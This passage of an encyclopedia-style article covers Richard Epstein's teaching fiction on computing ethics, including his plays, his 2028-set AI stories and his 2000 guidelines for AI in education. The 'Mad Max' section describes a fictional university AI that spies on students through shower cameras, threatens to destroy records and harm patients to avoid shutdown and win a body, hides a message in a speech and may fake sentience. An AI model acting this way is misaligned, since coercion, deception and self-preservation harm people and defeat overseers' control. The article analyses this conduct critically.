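More careful measurement gives mixed results. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) develops a questionnaire and compares people with and without ethics training in computing. It still relies on self-report, but it separates several attitudes that a single question about interest would miss. Those with training scored higher on "personal effectiveness", the belief that they can bring about change (a regression coefficient of 0.30), and "system responsiveness", the belief that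 institutions would respond (0.27). They also valued ethics training slightly more (0.11). But they scored higher too on "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems (0.17), which many ethics teachers would want students to question. The difference in how much they valued marginalised people's perspectives was not statistically significant.

These are correlations, so they do not show that the courses caused the differences. People who already believe they can change things through technology may be more likely to take an ethics course. The results also cover computing ethics training in general, not the use of stories.

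Fiction is still a common teaching tool. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) describes case studies based on real events or fiction as a popular method, and bases its own case study on a film about an elderly man and his care robot. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) surveys more recent role-playing exercises and games. In one game, DecidArch, players represent different people with a stake in a software design and negotiate using cards that stand for interests, values and possible problems.

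Some newer exercises give participants a different role from Epstein's readers. In RoboCab, from *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), they act as engineers on a fictional self-driving taxi project in a European city. They identify which design decisions created ethical problems, in areas such as routing and remote assistance, then choose and justify measures to address them. In "The Case of the Killer Robot", students mostly judge other people's decisions after someone has died. RoboCab is closer to the work students will do, but it gives them less practice in working out who is responsible from conflicting testimony.

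*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) comes closer to testing fiction directly. It examines whether stories about particular users, with their own habits and needs, encourage people to think of harms and benefits themselves instead of relying on an AI system to predict them. Even a clear positive result would apply only partly to Epstein's scenario, because imagining what could go wrong with a product is a different skill from deciding who is to blame after something has gone wrong.

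The Killer Robot would be fairly easy to test. One group of students could read it while another spent the same time on lectures covering the same ideas. Both groups would then analyse an unfamiliar accident. Graders who did not know which group each student was in would count the causes the student found and check how well the student's judgments were supported. Comparing students' verdicts after the first article and after the last would show whether they had changed their minds, but not whether they could reason better about a new case.

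Good results on such a test would not show how the students would behave at work. Cindy Yardley gave in to pressure even though she knew that her test records were false. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes a similar pressure on real students, who may conclude that ethical judgment is unnecessary when the most desirable employers value only technical skill.

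## Epstein's stories, plays and guidelines on artificial intelligence

The best source for Epstein's views on artificial intelligence is his fall 2000 essay in *Intelligence*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He asks whether intelligent systems could weaken human consciousness and "steal" vital skills from people, but gives no evidence that such losses had begun. He spends most of the essay introducing the stories and plays that he hoped professors would use to discuss these questions.

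He ends by recommending a rule from *Jump Time*, a Jean Houston book he had read that summer. In Houston's account, the Great Council of the Iroquois had to consider the effects of every decision "unto the seventh generation to come". Epstein wanted people in computing to think the same way, and he suggested class discussions as a start. The rule works better as advice about what to consider than as a literal requirement, because seven generations is something like two centuries and nobody can forecast the effects of a computer system that far ahead. A company that automates a task usually compares costs over a few years. Under Epstein's rule, it would also ask whether anyone will still know how to do the task after the people who learned it have gone.

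### The AI Stories

The AI Stories grew out of a single story about the future in the Killer Robot book. One of the book's reviewers liked that story and wanted more, so Epstein began portraying the world around 2028 through invented newspaper articles, book reviews, infomercials, interviews and commencement addresses. He called the whole collection *Sunday, May 14, 2028* and put the 37 stories about AI and virtual reality on the web, sorted under eleven headings, including medicine, education and spirituality. Some are comic news reports, such as one about the hijacking of a pilotless airliner.

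In Epstein's opinion, "The Great Brain Robbery" "gets to the heart of the matter". It is an interview with Professor Lowe-Tignoff, a character from the book, who believes that intelligent systems are stealing human abilities in government, medicine and the arts. "Innocence and Knowledge" is an interview with Banki Yukamanda, a best-selling author who welcomes AI. He thinks that knowledge is a burden and that AI will free people from it.

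The two characters could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether knowledge has value apart from its results. If it has none, patients need not care whether doctors still understand diagnosis, as long as the machine's diagnoses are correct. But people who have given up the knowledge cannot tell when the machine is wrong, and they depend on whoever controls it, which is a serious problem for Yukamanda's idea of freedom. Lowe-Tignoff's talk of stealing has a weakness too, because people often hand over tasks willingly and may each have a good reason, even if a whole profession loses a skill as a result.

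In another story, an expert system (a program built to reproduce the knowledge of human specialists) composes the seventh symphony that Tchaikovsky might have written if he had lived longer. The premiere is such a success that some people fear for human composers.

The Berkeley Ethics Advisor is an expert system that knows more about ethics than any human expert. Epstein asks whether it only advises people or makes their ethical decisions for them. One test is whether users can explain the reasons for a recommendation and would reject it if those reasons were bad. If they can say only that the system recommended it, they have let the system decide. The danger is that people who start by taking advice can gradually come to let the system decide, especially if it is nearly always right.

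Cindy Yardley, the tester in the Killer Robot scenario, needed courage more than information, so even a perfect adviser would have helped her little.

### "Mad Max" and the Turing test

Epstein wrote the play "Mad Max: Beyond Turing Drone" for a conference on the future of the Turing test, held at Dartmouth College in January 2000. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer without seeing either, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Dartmouth students read the play aloud after the conference banquet, and Epstein reported that the audience liked it.

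Epstein's *Mad Max* takes place in 2050, when machines have been passing the Turing test for decades and nobody doubts their intelligence. Harry Brownstone, who led the project that built Max, thinks that people owe nothing to a machine that is intelligent but not sentient, but that unplugging a sentient one would be "a form of murder". The test cannot show whether Max is sentient. As Brownstone says, a machine can pass it only by pretending to be human.

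Max runs Silicon Valley University, where the experts from "The Case of the Killer Robot" also work. He guards the buildings, teaches courses, does research and controls systems at the medical center. He tells Brownstone in a pleading voice that he is sentient and suffering. He has fallen in love with a student, Bridgett Murphy, whom he watches through security cameras that he persuaded the university to put in the shower rooms. He demands a human-like body to have a relationship with her. He threatens to destroy the university's records if it refuses, and to harm patients as well if anyone approaches his backup power supply, thousands of batteries around the campus.

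Brownstone and Beverly Harris, a psychologist who treats computers, believe Max and want to give him the body. Robert Worthmore, the university's president, replies that a machine intelligent enough to pass the Turing test could also lie about being sentient. He adds that even if Max is sentient, the university should not reward him for threatening people. This is a good point, because Max's suffering would give people a reason to help him but would not entitle him to whatever he demanded.

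Max offers three proofs that he is sentient, and a federal task force later answers each of them.

- **Reincarnation.** Max claims to be the reincarnation of Derrick Wallingford, a well-known figure in computing who died a few months before Max first ran. He describes private episodes that Wallingford's brother says only Derrick could know. The task force discovers that the brother once kept a diary on a computer, and that it contained some of these details.
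- **Power over other minds.** Max says he can make students want alcohol, then cigarettes, then guns, by the force of his mind alone. Demand for each rises sharply on the day he names. The task force considers this his most compelling evidence, but concludes only that scientists should investigate a new natural phenomenon. A power to influence people does not show that Max has experiences.
- **A guiding spirit.** Every tenth letter of a speech Max gave in 2043 spells out a message that he is Wallingford and wants a human-like body by 2050. Harris thinks a "daimon", or guiding spirit, planted this goal in him. Max offers to help computer scientists confirm that it did not come from his original software. The task force answers that he is so far beyond human understanding that he could have produced the evidence himself.

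The task force is right that none of this proves sentience. The hidden message also casts doubt on Max's love story, because he wanted a body seven years before he made his threats and probably before he met Bridgett. The task force suggests he may have wanted political power and pretended to be in love so that people would believe he was sentient.

The task force also argues more generally that an artificial intelligence can mimic anything, so no behaviour can prove that it is sentient. Worthmore has already noticed that Max knows how people talk about love, suffering and rebirth, because he has studied the great works of literature and philosophy and has even taught a course on Tibetan Buddhism. Today's language models raise the same difficulty because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model can describe pain movingly because many people have done so before, so its description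 is weak evidence that it feels pain. This does not show that it feels nothing, however, and the task force accepts that too, concluding that nobody can settle the question.

### The law against claiming to be sentient

The security agencies destroy Max without waiting for an answer. They trick him into copying most of the university's data to other sites, then evacuate the campus and attack his power supply. One agent explains that Max's sentience did not really interest them. They acted because machines like him threatened "human dominance on this planet".

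World leaders then agree on a law requiring the automatic termination of any computer that claims to be sentient. The agents argue that computers already make many important decisions, and that if people also owed them compassion, humans would lose control. They expect this would lead to a war that humans would lose.

The ban is badly aimed, because Max was dangerous for his control of the university's records and medical systems, which he could have threatened without mentioning his feelings. A second new law, which requires advanced systems to have an off switch controlled by security agencies, deals with this danger much more directly. The ban would also make it harder to discover whether any machine is sentient. A machine that had feelings and wanted to survive would hide them, so people could not conclude from its silence that it had none. When Worthmore calls the penalty extreme and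 asks what would happen to a being with a good heart, a CIA agent replies that such a being would not belong on Earth.

After the lights fade, Max speaks from the bardo, the state between death and rebirth in Tibetan Buddhism. He calls the humans "a bunch of idiots". He really was Wallingford, and he meant the alcohol, cigarettes and guns as a joke. He first became aware of his own existence when one of his cameras focused on a rosebud. He watched the flower until its petals fell, and realised that the university would one day replace him. This made him greedy, "not so much for power" as for a kind of immortality, and he wanted to have a child with Bridgett. The flower explains his last word, "Rosebud", which the agents could not understand.

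The speech shows the audience that the agents killed a sentient being and misjudged his motives, but not that the task force reasoned badly, since Max never gave it evidence that could settle the question. Epstein settles it by letting the audience hear from Max after his death, which no real investigator could do. The speech does not excuse Max, who threatened patients and took Bridgett hostage. He was both sentient and dangerous, and the new law does not allow anyone to consider these separately.

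### "The Sunshine Borgs" and "ElderCare VR"

In Epstein's *The Sunshine Borgs*, a man goes on trial for the death of a robot, which reverses the situation in "The Case of the Killer Robot". Sam Tracy was a successful playwright until 2028, when a program called Chipspeare had a hit on Broadway and his own play closed within a month. Forty years later, his son, who manufactures domestic robots, gives him one called Victoria. Sam decides to make her crash. He orders her to want a Tony Award for playwriting "more than existence itself", then tells her that her play is worthless, though he hasn't read it. She throws herself out of an eighth-floor window.

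The defence argues that Victoria died because of a software fault and that the manufacturer should have made her more robust. This may be true, but Sam was deliberately looking for a fault. A character named Richard Epstein, the play's author, testifies that Sam threw away a script with a happy ending, and urges the jury to convict. Sam complains, "What a cop out!" when the play ends before the foreman can read the verdict.

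Sam says he would have acted differently if he had seen even a slight chance that Victoria was sentient. His lawyer, also a robot, says that she has feelings but cannot prove it. If Sam means what he says, he should have asked himself how sure he was before he tried to break Victoria. The Pennsylvania law in the play makes it a crime to cause the wrongful death of a robot and defines death as damage beyond repair, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that Victoria felt anything. This protects robots that may be sentient, but also any that are not.

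The reviewer for Fondazione Bassetti found the play "too close to the bone to make you really laugh". The reviewer also describes another Epstein play, "NanoBytes", about molecule-sized computers that people can have injected to stop antisocial behaviour.

Epstein wrote "ElderCare VR" for a conference on computer ethics at Dartmouth in July 2000. It follows James Woodword, a billionaire dying in a nursing home in 2030. He spends his time in virtual reality with a simulation of his late wife. His closest friend is a robot nurse, and he has not had a human visitor in several years.

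On Father's Day, James's son Robert seems to visit him three times in virtual reality. The first visitor tries to sell him a newsletter about immortality, and the second persuades him to cut Robert out of his will. The third, whose shirt reads "The Real Robert Woodword", confesses that he ruined the life of his twin brother, Jacob, and persuades James to leave Jacob everything. Jacob, an identity thief whom James disowned decades earlier, now designs the home's virtual reality and created all three visitors.

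Jacob intends to give the money to good causes and insists that the confession was true, but he deceived a dying man about who was speaking to him. James argues with the nurse about whether people exchange anything beyond information when they meet. Whatever the answer, the fraud gives James a practical reason to care about meeting in person. Robert lives thousands of miles away and rarely calls, so James has little to compare the impostor with.

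### Guidelines for AI in education

In 2000 Epstein and Robert M. Aiken also published a set of principles for educational software, *Ethical Guidelines for AI in Education: Starting a Conversation*, in volume 11 of the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. The reference list of *Teaching and learning in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) gives their names only as R. M. Aiken and R. Epstein. But Richard Epstein had written a paper with Aiken in 1987, so there is little doubt that this is the same man.

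Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI in Education*, describe how the guidelines work. Aiken and Epstein begin with several "dimensions of human being": ethical, aesthetic, social, intellectual and physical, together with psychological traits such as the ability to lead a happy life. They then set out two general rules. Educational AI should not diminish the student in any of these dimensions, and it should improve the student in at least one. If Δᵢ stands for the change in dimension i, the rules amount to:

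Δᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Δᵢ > 0 for at least one i

Economists call this kind of change a Pareto improvement, though they usually apply the idea to different people rather than to different sides of one person. A tutoring program that greatly improved a student's algebra but left the student slightly lonelier would fail this standard, because a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another. Designers would also need a way to measure these changes and a baseline for comparison. A student using the program might be lonelier than in a good class but less lonely than when studying alone.

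"Mad Max" illustrates what the rules are meant to prevent. Bridgett's grades rise sharply when Max helps her, but he ends up writing her term papers, so she loses the practice of writing them herself.

Ten more specific principles follow the two general rules. Some, such as avoiding information overload, would apply to almost any educational software. Holmes and colleagues pick out two as the most specific to AI. Under Principle 7, designers should give teachers new and creative roles, and systems "should not attempt to replace the teacher". Under Principle 10, designers should avoid glorifying computers in a way that diminishes the human role and people's potential to learn and grow. Epstein expressed a similar worry about lost skills in his essay of the same year.

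### What followed the guidelines

Aiken and Epstein had hoped to start a conversation, but few people joined in. Two decades later, Holmes and colleagues reported that researchers in the field had not widely adopted the guidelines and that there had been a "striking paucity" of work explicitly about ethics. Workshops on the subject in 2018 and 2019 drew few people. Holmes and colleagues then sent a survey to 60 leading researchers, and 17 replied. The respondents broadly agreed that the field needed to pay more attention to ethics, although five saw interest growing. Those who replied were probably more interested in ethics than those who did not, so the survey may overstate how much researchers cared about it.

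More work had appeared by 2024, but it did not necessarily build on the earlier guidelines. Agarwal (2024), in *Ethical framework for AI in education*, reviewed 25 articles from 2010 to 2022, a range that excluded Aiken and Epstein's paper, and found six main values: non-discrimination, data stewardship, human oversight, goodwill, explicability and educational aptness. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) still found a "paucity of guidelines" on how to put general principles into practice.

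Universities, governments and researchers have since produced many more AI guidelines. EDUCAUSE's *AI Ethical Guidelines* (2025) are for higher education and start from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on the ethics of research with human subjects. Downes (2025) notes that they contain eight principles, each illustrated by a scenario.

The European Union published its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* in March 2026. They cover AI that supports teachers, students and schools, and explain the EU's regulations. Unlike Aiken and Epstein, who could only ask designers to follow their principles, governments can require schools and companies to follow rules.

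Some newer advice resembles theirs. *The Landscape of AI in Science Education* (2026) recommends treating AI as a partner and leaving teachers the authority to make decisions, much like principle 7. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026) offers separate checklists for designers, students and institutions. These cover students' emotions and independence as well as their learning, which is similar to Aiken and Epstein's concern with the whole person. The similarities do not show that the 2000 guidelines influenced either work, since anyone who thought carefully about AI in classrooms might reach the same conclusions.
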